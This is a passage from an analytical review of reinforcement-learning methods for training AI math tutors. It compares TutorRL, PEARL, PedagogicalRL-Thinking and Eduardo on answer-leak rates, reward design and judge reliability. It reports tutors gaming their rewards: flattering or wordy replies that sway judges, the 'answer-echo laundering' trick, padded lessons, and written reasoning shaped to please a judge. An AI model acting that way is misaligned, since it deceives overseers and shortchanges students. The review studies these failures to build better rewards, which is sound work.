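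Raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 cut leaks by 64 points and reduced the solve-rate gain by only 5 points, so the student evidently didn't need most of what the tutor had been giving away. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cut leaks by another 20 points and reduced the gain by another 10. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* cites these experiments as making the trade-off explicit. That description fits the trained versions, but every version with the ordinary penalty also beat the untrained model on both measures.

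Leakage doesn't fall steadily as λ rises. The tutor with λ at 1.0 leaked more than the one at 0.75 (18.4% against 10.6%) and helped the student slightly less. Chance variation across the 500 test conversations could shift these leak rates by about three points either way, which is too little to explain the difference. The more likely cause is luck in training, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn can be unstable, and they report only one figure for each setting. They describe the trade-off as controllable, but a developer who wanted a 10% leak rate couldn't get it by picking λ from this table, and would have to train several tutors and test them.

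Without the solve-rate term, the tutor earns its reward only by satisfying the judge. It gave away the answer in 3.4% of conversations, and the student gained 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model. The penalty trains the tutor to withhold the answer, while the solve-rate term rewards it for still helping the student. Part of the 7.6-point gain probably came from the student having another chance to think about the problem, which any conversation provides.

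Some versions also plan each reply in text that the student doesn't see. With the hard reward, planning raised the gain from 12.6 to 20.5 points, but with the ordinary reward at λ = 1.5 it lowered the gain from 21.2 to 17.0. Leaks rose slightly in both cases. It's unclear from these runs whether planning helps.

The SFT and DPO tutors are useful comparisons for TutorRL because they learned from similar simulated conversations and the same judges. For SFT, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept about 14,000 examples that the judges had accepted. For a multi-turn form of DPO, they made 36,000 pairs of better and worse conversations. Both tutors leaked answers more than the untrained model did. Multi-turn DPO compares entire conversations, so TutorRL's advantage over it can't come only from looking beyond a single turn. A plausible reason is that TutorRL keeps learning from new conversations of its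 own.

With λ at 1.25, TutorRL's small open model achieved almost the same gain as GPT-4o with less than half the leaks. But GPT-4o was only given a prompt, while TutorRL's model was trained with the same student used in the test, on problems from the same collection. The test judge also used the leakage instructions from training.

MathTutorBench is a better check because its conversations come from other sources. On its basic teaching task, the win rate over human teachers rose from 37% to 57% with λ = 1.25, though the SFT tutor reached 64%. The score for locating a student's mistake fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. As with SocraticLM's dialogues, the training changed how the tutor replies more than how well it understands the student.

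### Does LearnLM withhold too much?

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM 2.0 may penalize leaking answers too heavily, which would make it less useful to students who need more direct help. Their results fit this reading, since the tutor with λ at 1.5 produced about five times LearnLM's gain and leaked in only about one conversation in twenty. One person who role-played a student for Google also found an earlier LearnLM too reticent.

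Another possible explanation is that LearnLM was following its prompt, which said never to reveal the answer. Google has described training it to follow teaching instructions, not penalizing it for leaks, so a teacher who wanted more direct help could have asked for it. The 16-turn limit may also hurt a tutor that takes small steps. The result is good evidence that LearnLM helped this student little under this prompt, but weak evidence about how well it would help a struggling child under a better one.

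Results from a newer Google model suggest that a tutor can help a lot while rarely giving away the answer. When Macina and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in October 2026, it gave away the solution in 5% of conversations. The student's gain on the tutored problem was 0.41, where 1 means reaching a perfect solve rate. In that test, the student couldn't see the tutor's words after the conversation, so it could copy only what it had written itself.

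All of these results depend on how one language model responds to teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated student may not reflect the diversity of real learners, that they covered only mathematics, and that they didn't test any of their tutors with real students. They also point out that measuring learning properly would require testing students later on whether they can apply what they learned. In addition, the simulated student was prompted to cooperate, which many real students won't do.

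### The 2026 re-test

Macina and Sachan, who co-wrote the original paper, later worked with Kapur to retest the released TutorRL-7B. It leaked the answer in 83% of conversations, and the untrained Qwen model did so in 93%. In the 2025 tests, the untrained model had leaked the answer in only 29%.

| | 2025 test | 2026 re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
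| Problems | 500 from Big-Math | 494 from Big-Math |
| Judge of leaks | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Turn limit | 16 | 22 |
| Leak rate of the untrained model | 29.3% | 92.9% |
| Leak rate of TutorRL | 5.4% to 25.1% with the ordinary penalty | 82.8% |

The untrained model had the same weights in both tests, so its 64-point rise must come from the way Macina and colleagues ran and judged the conversations. That difference in method, not a decline in TutorRL's tutoring, explains the discrepancy.

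The definition of a leak probably matters most. Under the judge's 2025 instructions, a leak mainly meant giving the full answer at once or solving the problem without the student. Under the 2026 rule, the tutor also leaks if it names the key method or formula before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic, even if it phrases the step as a question. If Julie's student says they don't know how to start and the tutor asks what 12 times 2 is, the 2025 judge would probably treat this as a guiding question. The 2026 judge could well treat it as a leak, because the tutor has already turned "twice as many" into a multiplication. The new rule is closer to what a good teacher would want, since choosing the operation is the hard part.

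The newer judges also receive the correct answer, which makes it easier to detect when a tutor has stated it. A limit of 22 turns gives the tutor more chances to reveal the answer. The student now always speaks first, and the tutor gets a new, longer prompt that includes some of the stricter rules. TutorRL was trained with a simpler prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not follow the new one closely. Macina and colleagues didn't make these changes one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

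It is possible to satisfy the stricter rule. Besides Gemini 3.1 Pro, the open model Qwen3.8-27B also did well, leaking in only 9% of conversations despite having no tutor training. Both models are much newer than TutorRL's base model and can plan their replies before answering, which the released TutorRL-7B doesn't do.

TutorRL and its own base model differ by ten points. That gap is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 79% to 86% and from 91% to 95%, but it is a small improvement for training meant to stop leaks. The tutor may have learned to avoid what the old judge penalized while still doing things that judge allowed, such as supplying the method. Or the released model may have been trained with a weak penalty. The description eth-nlped published with it doesn't give λ. If λ was 0.5, the drop was already small in 2025, from 29.3% to 25.1%.

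Other measures in the re-test also point to a modest improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated TutorRL's teaching at 2.3 out of 5 and the base model's at 1.9. The student's gain on the tutored problem was 0.22 with TutorRL and 0.18 with the base model, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement may also depend on a cooperative student. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) found that when simulated students pressed for the answer, TutorRL-7B gave it away about as often as its base model did. The paper counted only stated final answers as leaks.

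Macina and colleagues attribute the weakness to the reward. The student is tested on the same problem and can still see what the tutor wrote, so giving away the answer always raises the solve rate, and the penalty has to counteract the rest of the reward.

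## PEARL and PedagogicalRL-Thinking: rewarding guidance and reasoning

TutorRL's reward depends on whether the student can solve the problem afterward and whether a judge accepts the conversation. A tutor can do well on both without asking the student to check an answer or explain a step. Two methods from 2026 reward more than this. PEARL, which Chang and colleagues presented in May, scores each dialogue on eight teaching criteria. *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, January 2026) introduces PedagogicalRL-Thinking, which keeps most of TutorRL's reward and adds a score for the reasoning that the tutor writes before each reply.

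### PEARL's student and judge

PEARL gives its simulated student a cognitive profile, which it keeps separate from reply generation. The profile rates the student as low, medium or high on five dimensions, for a total between 5 and 15. Unlike SocraticLM's student, a PEARL student keeps the same profile throughout, so the tutor can discover it. When Chang and colleagues gave students with different profiles the same tutor and problems, the share of correct responses rose almost linearly with the total.

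But controlling the simulated student's ability doesn't guarantee that it makes useful mistakes. In dialogues about 500 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 66% of the student's turns as correct attempts and found a misconception in only 1.7%. A tutor trained with this student gets plenty of practice with hesitation, which appeared in almost half of the turns, but little in working out what a student has misunderstood. These figures also don't establish whether the simulated student resembles a real one.

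The reward comes from PEARL-RM, a judge that Chang and colleagues built by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 803,000 examples. In each example, Gemini 3 Pro scored a tutoring dialogue on one criterion and explained the score. The judge receives the whole dialogue, the correct solution and the student's profile. The table lists the eight criteria, how often PEARL-RM agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on new dialogues, and the scores of three tutors out of 100.

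| Criterion | What the tutor should do | Agreement with Gemini 3 Pro | Base model | PEARL | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Explain, calculate and correct without errors | 94% | 87.9 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Leakage control | Leave the answer and the decisive steps to the student | 90% | 63.8 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| Completeness | Cover the necessary steps and reach the right answer | 97% | 93.1 | 96.1 | 97.9 |
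| Cognitive load | Keep replies short, clear and relevant | 86% | 89.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 |
| Socratic guidance | Ask questions that keep the student doing the work | 82% | 79.1 | 88.6 | 96.4 |
| Metacognition | Prompt the student to check and explain, then sum up the method | 79% | 50.0 | 95.0 | 74.8 |
| Adaptation | Change approach when the student is stuck | 81% | 81.2 | 90.7 | 97.5 |
| Emotional support | Encourage, and treat mistakes as chances to learn | 97% | 92.6 | 95.1 | 97.8 |
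| Average | | 88% | 79.6 | 92.9 | 93.9 |

The definition of leakage is more flexible than TutorRL's penalty λ allowed. The judge may accept a direct explanation when a student has made enough attempts or remains stuck, which answers the objection that tutors sometimes need to explain things directly. But the judge may also accept one when the student explicitly asks for it. Outside the simulation, this exception could undo much of the criterion's purpose, because students who want to avoid the work will ask for the answer.

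### Combining eight scores

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them and use the average as the reward in GRPO. Chang and colleagues object that the criteria whose scores vary most then dominate training. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows a second problem. Suppose two dialogues are each scored 0 or 1 on two criteria, and the worse dialogue meets neither. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better dialogue an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one criterion or both, so training can't distinguish a partial success from a complete one.

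Their remedy is to calculate an advantage for each criterion k separately,

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ in the group) / standard deviation of rₖ in the group,

and then add them up, with weights w if some criteria matter more:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ.

The better dialogue now gets 0.71 for meeting one criterion and 1.41 for meeting both. A last step rescales the totals across the whole training batch, so adding criteria doesn't make the updates larger. PEARL likewise combines advantages instead of raw scores.

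Giving every criterion equal influence can exaggerate small differences. If eight dialogues score between 0.95 and 0.97 on emotional support, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes these differences count as much as the difference between leaking and not leaking. PEARL also converts the judge's scores into a few discrete levels, which should help because nearly equal scores become identical and then contribute nothing.

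### How a leak can win

A criterion that is merely one of eight can also be outvoted by the rest. Suppose a tutor holds two dialogues about Julie's book. In the first it explains the solution warmly and clearly, states that the answer is 42, has the student explain it back, and sums up the method. In the second it lets the student work out each step, but its questions are a little long and it ends abruptly. A judge might give these scores:

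| Criterion | Telling | Guiding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leakage control | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Completeness | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Cognitive load | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Socratic guidance | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Metacognition | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Adaptation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Emotional support | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Average** | **0.79** | **0.76** |

The dialogue that gives away the answer has the higher average, and separate advantages increase its lead. It scores higher on five criteria, lower on two and the same on one, so with equal weights its total is (5 − 2) × 0.71, or about +2.1, and the guiding dialogue gets −2.1. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, raises the same objection to this method, noting that a conversation with a serious safety violation can still have a positive total if its other scores are high enough.

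A gate prevents this by making the other scores depend on the criterion that matters most. In the form that Liu, Dong and colleagues describe, a reward rₖ counts only if another reward rₗ reaches a threshold t:

rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

With leakage control as the gate and a threshold of 0.5, the telling dialogue loses its other seven scores, so its average falls to 0, while the guiding dialogue keeps its 0.76. Giving leakage a larger weight is an alternative, but they found that a model may still optimize whichever reward is easiest to increase, even when another has a much larger weight. Being warm and clear is probably easier for a language model than drawing out a student's reasoning, so a gate is the safer choice for a tutor. The gate does require a reliable judge, because wrongly detecting leakage even once removes the whole reward.

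### What each part of PEARL contributed

PEARL starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model with 30 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 193,000 examples in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, tutored simulated students. They then added the remaining parts one after another.

| Version | Accuracy | Leakage control | Guidance | Metacognition | Average of all eight | Rounds |
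|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.9 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 50.0 | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| + fine-tuning on dialogues | 79.7 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 55.4 | 79.4 | 6.9 |
| + controllable student | 83.5 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| + reinforcement learning on combined scores | 87.3 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| + separate advantages | 86.6 | 84.7 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| + discrete scores and length penalty | 94.0 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

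Imitation again had mixed effects, improving leakage control by almost 14 points but lowering accuracy by 8, with no change in the average. Separate advantages then raised leakage control from 74.1 to 84.7, so the other criteria did not outweigh it in practice. This is probably because the combined score had given leakage too little influence.

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of the dialogues, to almost 17 rounds, close to the test's limit of 20. None of the eight criteria directly penalizes long lessons, and each extra round is another chance to ask a probing question or have the student reflect. The model could therefore score better by prolonging lessons, even if this bored students. Chang and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by 0.98 for every turn, which leaves 87% of it after 7 turns and 74% after 15. This penalty was enough to bring the dialogues back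 to 7 rounds.

Accuracy also rose by more than 7 points in this last step, perhaps because a shorter lesson has fewer opportunities for mistakes. Guidance fell by 4 points. Chang and colleagues introduced the discrete scores and the length penalty together, so it's unclear which of them raised accuracy.

To keep training stable, PEARL also uses GSPO, the variant of GRPO with one ratio for the whole dialogue. That ratio is

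s = [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]^(1/L),

where y is the tutor's text, L is its length in tokens, π is the updated model and π₀ is the model that held the dialogue. The exponent turns the ratio into an average per token, so a few unusual words can't cause a large update. PEARL clips s between 0.9997 and 1.0004. That range looks absurdly narrow, but a ratio of 1.0004 over 1,000 tokens makes the whole text about 1.5 times as likely.

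### How good is PEARL?

PEARL averages 92.9, ahead of GPT-5.1 (91.8) and just behind Gemini 3 Flash. It scores far above open models built for education, such as MuduoLLM-14B (59.2) and InnoSpark-plus-72B (51.9), which did worse than PEARL's base model. This is a strong result for a 30-billion-parameter model, but it depends heavily on one criterion, metacognition, which accounts for over 40% of PEARL's improvement on its base model. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on each of the other seven criteria, and without metacognition the averages are 96.7 for Gemini and 92.6 for PEARL.

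Metacognition is also the criterion on which PEARL-RM agreed least with Gemini 3 Pro. PEARL-RM judged the model during training and also produced the scores in both tables, so some of the 45-point gain in metacognition probably does not reflect better teaching.

One of the two dialogues that Chang and colleagues print suggests what the judge may be rewarding. The student has to decide which of three equations have the same graph, and cancels x + 2 without considering that it might be zero. The tutor asks about this, and the student gives the right condition. With the next equation, the student divides by x + 2 again, and then cancels it once more after the tutor objects. The tutor finally states both cases itself. At the end, it congratulates the student on "careful attention to domain restrictions", which the student had repeatedly failed to show. The tutor was skilled at catching every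 mistake, but its closing summary looks like reflection without requiring the student to reflect.

Some independent evidence supports PEARL. Expert teachers agreed with PEARL-RM's preference in 90 of 100 pairs of dialogues, though these were the easy cases because Chang and colleagues had picked pairs that Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly differently. Two other evaluators reached 88. PEARL also still outscored the base model with other simulated students, by 93.5 to 78.6 with SocraticLM's student and 93.3 to 82.3 with MathDial's, so the tutor has not merely adapted to one student. But none of the eight criteria measures what a student can do after the lesson.

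### PedagogicalRL-Thinking

Lee and colleagues do keep that test. They use the same student model as TutorRL, problems from the same collection, and the same instructions for judging leaks and helpfulness. Their tutor is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It writes out its reasoning before every reply, but the student sees only the reply.

The first addition is a prompt, based on George Polya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*, that instructs the tutor to lead the student through four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out, and look back. In the problem about Julie's book, the tutor would first check that the student understands the question is about half of the *remaining* pages, and at the end it would ask whether 42 makes sense. The standard prompt only instructs the tutor to guide the student and not reveal the answer.

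The second addition is a judge that reads the tutor's reasoning and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A quarter of the score depends on whether the reasoning considers the student's level and likely misconceptions. The other quarters cover the planning of the lesson, the connections between concepts, and whether the tutor is trying to help the student understand or just solving the problem. The whole reward is

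r = S + 0.75(P − 1) + 0.3(T − 0.6).

S is the student's solve rate after the dialogue. P is 1 if the leakage judge and the helpfulness judge both accept the dialogue, and 0 otherwise. T is the score for the reasoning. Lee and colleagues describe 0.6 as a quality threshold, but it has no effect on training because it lowers every reward by the same amount and GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

P is a strict test, but its result only adds to or subtracts from the reward, so good reasoning can partly make up for giving the answer away. Suppose one tutor reasons very well about the student (T = 1) but then states the answer, for a solve rate of 0.9. Another reasons poorly (T = 0.4) but guides the student acceptably, for a solve rate of 0.3. Without the reasoning score, the first tutor's reward is 0.15 and the second's is 0.30. With it, the rewards are 0.27 and 0.24, so the tutor that gave the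 answer away is rewarded more.

The table shows the results on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leak rate | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.1 | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard prompt, reasoning reward | 28.4 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Polya prompt | 27.5 | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Polya prompt, reasoning reward | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without reasoning | 12.0 | 30.0% | 18.0% |
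| DeepSeek-V3.2, untrained, Polya prompt | 39.0 | 11.0% | 82.0% |

The tutor with both additions did best among the trained tutors on every measure. Lee and colleagues emphasize that with the Polya prompt, the reasoning reward cut leaks by 19.6%. This 4.2-point drop could be due to chance with 500 conversations, and it mostly reverses the extra leaks that the Polya prompt had caused. The best tutor's improvement over the one with neither addition was very small for two new components: it gained 1.3 points more and leaked 0.8 points less.

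We also don't know how much a second training run would differ from the first. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper about models that must decide when to speak, repeated one of its training runs three times and found more variation between the runs than between different rewards. Without such repeats, these results are too close together to establish that the reasoning reward works.

The large gap in the table is between the tutor without reasoning and all the others. Lee and colleagues attribute it to reasoning, but that tutor is also a different, older model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the model. The untrained DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, beat the best trained tutor on all three measures with only the Polya prompt. That is a strong argument for prompting for anyone who can afford to run the larger model. Gemini 3 Pro's result is hard to believe,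 because it leaked in 39% of cases but raised the solve rate by only 1 point. Leaks on that scale should have helped the student far more, so the test may have mishandled Gemini's replies.

### Better teaching or a better-pleased judge

PedagogicalRL-Thinking used GPT-4o mini for all three judges and to measure leaks and helpfulness in the test. This is worrying given the results of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on medical and science questions using lists of criteria as the reward. One of its judges was GPT-4o mini, and three much stronger models checked that judge's verdicts. Of the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly credited in the medical answers, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model's scores from GPT-4o mini kept rising after its real progress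 had stopped.

A stronger judge reduced this problem considerably but did not solve it. The three strong judges preferred the trained medical model's answer in 86% of cases when they used the list of criteria, but preferred the *untrained* model's in 78% when they compared the answers without the list. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this happened because about 90% of the list's weight was on things an answer should contain and very little was on things it should avoid, which are much harder to list in full.

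Mahmoud and colleagues' models wrote single answers, not lessons, so the numbers don't carry over to tutoring, but the mechanism probably does. PEARL's 17-round dialogues are an example, since its criteria described good moves but didn't penalize making too many. Criteria that combine several requirements are especially weak. The most common error they found was a judge crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion. PEARL's metacognition criterion combines finding mistakes, explaining one's thinking and summing up, so a tutor may earn much of that score with the summary alone.

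Models can also influence a judge more directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the known ways to do this. TutorRL's assurance to a student that "we're not giving the answer away" may be an example, since it is more useful to a judge checking for leaked answers than to the student.

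Adding criteria makes a reward better reflect good tutoring when they cover something the old reward missed, as PEARL's accuracy criterion does for a tutor that teaches a mistake. But each criterion needs a judge that can assess it, and the gains are weak evidence unless a different judge confirms them, as one did for TutorRL's leak rates. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known weaknesses of a judge a model goes on to exploit, so that developers can screen a judge before they train with it. Macina and colleagues avoid much of the problem because their reward doesn't specify any teaching moves.

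### Does the reasoning show how the tutor decides?

A tutor's written reasoning would be useful to a teacher if it explained the tutor's choices. Suppose the tutor writes that Julie's student overlooked "twice as many", and then asks about those words. The diagnosis may have led to the question, or the tutor might have asked it anyway and written the diagnosis because training rewards reasoning that mentions misconceptions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the general point that written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind an answer.

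One could test this by editing the reasoning so that it blames the student's addition instead, then checking whether the next question changes. Lee and colleagues report no such test. They had GPT-5-mini label the tutors' sentences, and also sorted the reasoning by type. With the Polya prompt, the reasoning reward reduced unfocused trial and error from 1.7% to 0.8% of the reasoning. Their evidence supports the claim that the reward slightly changes what tutors write, which is narrower than their conclusion that it reshapes how tutors reason about teaching. Most of the visible differences, including longer reasoning and less praise, came from the prompt.

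Even a reward aimed directly at this problem can fail. *Why2Speak* rewarded a model for making decisions that depended on its reasoning, but the dependence did not increase, probably because the model could earn the reward by relying on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that rewards for correct answers and for faithful reasoning largely canceled each other out when weighted equally. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), however, proposes rewards that do increase the reasoning's effect on the answer.

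PedagogicalRL-Thinking instead rewards the tutor for how its reasoning reads. The tutor can therefore raise its score, without any intent to game the reward, by writing about the student's needs more often, whether or not its reply takes them into account. After such training, reasoning that sounds thoughtful is weaker evidence of a thoughtful decision than it was before. Macina and colleagues remove the tutor's reasoning before their judges see the dialogue, so the judges can reward only what the tutor tells the student.

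## Eduardo: testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues published Eduardo, which trains a tutor against a simulated student, as TutorRL does, but measures the student's learning differently. In TutorRL's test, the student can copy the answer from the dialogue, so the tutor can raise the part of the reward meant to measure learning by giving the answer away.

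As in an ordinary exam, Eduardo's test gives the student a new question and hides everything the tutor said. Macina and colleagues found that this doesn't stop a tutor from giving away solutions, so they added two pass-or-fail checks, which they call gates.

### The new test

Every training problem has a near-transfer partner with the same solution structure but different numbers or a different story. A partner for Julie's problem might be about Omar, who has 200 fence posts to paint. He painted 20 yesterday and twice as many today, and he wants to paint half of the rest tomorrow. He needs to paint 70 tomorrow, so a student who only memorized Julie's answer, 42, gets it wrong.

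Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write these partners for problems from Big-Math, the collection that TutorRL used. Gemini then solved each new problem in a fresh conversation that didn't include the intended answer, and they kept the problem only if the two answers matched. The student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem in a pair 16 times without help. They rejected partners that the student solved more than 75% of the time, or that were much easier or harder for it than the original. In the 8,671 pairs they released, the student solves about 29% of the originals and 28% of the partners.

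Some of the pairs are very close. In one, the student must find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034. These numbers share four of their five prime factors (7, 11, 13 and 17), so a student with the first factorization in its notes has most of the second. Another pair is a better test of method. In the first problem, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. The student has to notice that m² − 2m equals 7, which gives 8 without solving the equation. In the second, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, and the same idea gives 14 for r² − 5r + 10.

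Near transfer is a modest goal, but few studies of AI tutors test for any transfer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* audited 88 of these studies and found the evidence especially thin on transfer and retention.

As a second precaution, the program masks the tutor's turns before the test, replacing everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)" and leaving the student's turns as they were. Suppose the tutor explains the whole solution to the Julie problem and the student replies "OK, thanks". The student then starts on the fence posts with only that reply to go on. If the student instead wrote that twice 12 is 24, so Julie has read 36 pages and has 84 left, it has a worked example to follow.

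The student model's weights never change, so "learning" here means how much its own notes help it on a test immediately afterward. This measure is still closer to what a teacher wants than TutorRL's test is.

### The gates and the reward

A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the dialogue along with the correct answer and votes three times on each gate. The majority decides.

The no-handover gate treats supplying either the method or the answer as a leak, following the strict definition from the re-test of TutorRL. But the tutor may name the method after the student has made an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example.

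The correctness gate fails a dialogue if the tutor says something false, rejects a correct step, confirms a wrong one, or leaves a student's mistake unaddressed at the end. TutorRL's judge checked none of this. The gate also fails a dialogue if the tutor dictates what the student should write or never tries to teach, because of two tricks that appeared while Macina and colleagues were developing the method. In the first, which they call answer-echo laundering, the tutor told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer survived the mask as the student's own words. In the second, the tutor wrote empty pleasantries and received credit for progress the student made alone.

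If a dialogue passes both gates, its reward depends on the normalized gain g. Let *before* be the student's solve rate on the new problem without any dialogue, and *after* its solve rate with the masked dialogue. Then

g = (after − before) / (1 − before), if after is higher than before,

g = after − before, otherwise.

Suppose the student's solve rate on the fence-post problem rises from 0.25 to 0.475. The largest possible rise was 0.75, so the gain is 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.30. The same rise from a starting point of 0.60 would be a gain of 0.56, because the largest possible rise would be only 0.40. The program measures the starting point before the dialogue starts, so the tutor can't increase its reward by making the student look worse at first.

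The complete reward is

g × e, if both gates pass and g is positive,

g, if both gates pass and g is zero or negative,

−0.2, if either gate fails.

The factor e discourages long-windedness. It equals 1 as long as the tutor stays within 150 tokens of visible text and 512 tokens of private reasoning per turn. Beyond a budget of b tokens, a turn of t tokens counts for

1 / (1 + ((t − b)/b)²).

If every reply had 300 visible tokens, e would be 0.5 and the reward in the example would drop from 0.30 to 0.15. The average across turns gives long turns more weight, so a tutor can't hide a lecture among short replies.

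The "hard" version of TutorRL also had a fixed penalty for failing. TutorRL's ordinary penalty had to outweigh whatever the tutor gained by telling the student the answer. But under Eduardo's test, telling should gain the tutor little or nothing, so a small penalty is enough to make it the worse choice. Macina and colleagues used −0.2 for every model they trained.

Under these gates, giving the solution away earns the lowest reward, with one exception that is probably rare. If a tutor guides honestly but confuses the student, so that the solve rate falls from 0.50 to 0.20, its reward is −0.30, which is less than it would have received for giving the solution away.

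### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part of the method contributes, Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model four times, once with all of them and three times with one missing. They tested each version on 494 new problems with the same student, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the leaks. They also had each version write the next reply in 500 dialogues from MathDial and 500 from the education company Eedi. The win rate is again the share of replies that Ped-RM scores above the human teacher's.

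| Training | Gain on the new problem | Leak rate | Win rate, MathDial | Win rate, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Eduardo | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, about twice as often as with them, but the student's gain was almost the same. So the test alone does not distinguish a tutor that teaches from one that gives away the solution.

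Macina and colleagues conclude that the tutor does not unlearn a behavior that doesn't lower its reward. Reinforcement learning changes a habit only if dialogues with that habit get more or less reward than the others. Eduardo compares 16 dialogues about each problem, using a more stable relative of GRPO. Suppose the tutor gives away the solution in eight dialogues about Julie's book and guides in the other eight, and the average gain is 0.24 in both halves. Then training favors neither half, and the tutor keeps its original habit. With the gates, the eight dialogues that give away the solution get a reward of −0.2 each, so training makes them less likely.

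This account of the reward is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model tended to tell students the answer before training. Its leak rate before training, 17%, is useless here because 70% of its turns reached the student empty after its private reasoning used up the token limit, and an empty turn can't leak anything. Telling may also have increased the reward slightly. Removing the gates also removed the rule against dictating, so the student may have repeated some of the tutor's solutions in its own messages, which the mask didn't hide.

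Testing the student on a new problem also seems to make the tutor less likely to give away the answer. In the table, when Macina and colleagues kept the gates but tested the student on the original problem, leaks rose from 31% to 47%. That makes sense, because copying the answer from its own notes then helps the student on the test. This result complicates the paper's summary, in which the gates determine whether the tutor gives away the answer and the test shapes how it teaches.

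The evidence for masking is the weakest. The version without masking leaked least, but 27% of its turns were empty and 40% of its dialogues were cut short, so its leak rate is unreliable too. Its replies in the MathDial and Eedi dialogues scored worse, but this may be due more to its runaway reasoning than to the missing mask.

Each version was trained only once, at one model size. Luck can matter a lot in this kind of training, as it probably did for TutorRL. The 30-point effect of the gates is probably too large to be luck, but the smaller differences in the table may be luck. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows which behavior each part affects, not whether each part is necessary.

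### Results from 4B to 27B

They then applied the same method and settings to four Qwen models. The table gives each result before and after training.

| Model | Gain on the new problem | Leak rate | Win rate, MathDial | Win rate, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.10 → 0.25 | 17% → 31% | 30% → 78% | 39% → 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 23% → 25% | 38% → 82% | 57% → 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 → 0.21 | 98% → 32% | 70% → 71% | 66% → 67% |
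| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.22 → 0.29 | 9% → 9% | 82% → 89% | 84% → 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (untrained) | 0.21 | 5% | 75% | 79% |

The two smallest models improved most, but part of the gain came from learning to finish their replies. The share of empty turns fell from 70% to 4% for the 4B model and from 20% to 2% for the 9B model. Those empty turns made the leak rates before training too low for a fair comparison. After training, both models still leaked about four times as often as the leading commercial models in the test.

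Qwen3-14B is the only model whose leak rate clearly fell. Its starting rate of 98% made learning from this reward difficult, because if all 16 dialogues about a problem fail a gate, they all earn −0.2 and the tutor learns nothing from them. At that rate, only about 28% of such groups would contain even one dialogue without a leak, but that was evidently enough. Ped-RM rated the model's replies in the MathDial and Eedi dialogues hardly any higher after training, so a tutor can learn to stop giving away answers without improving on that measure.

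Training did not lower the 27B model's leak rate. The untrained model leaked in only 9% of dialogues, which left less room for improvement, though Gemini's 5% rate suggests that some was possible. The win rate rose from 82% to 89% on MathDial, a difference too large to be chance, and fell from 84% to 82% on Eedi, which could easily be chance. MathDial is also the more favorable test, because Macina and colleagues had trained Ped-RM partly on MathDial teachers' questions.

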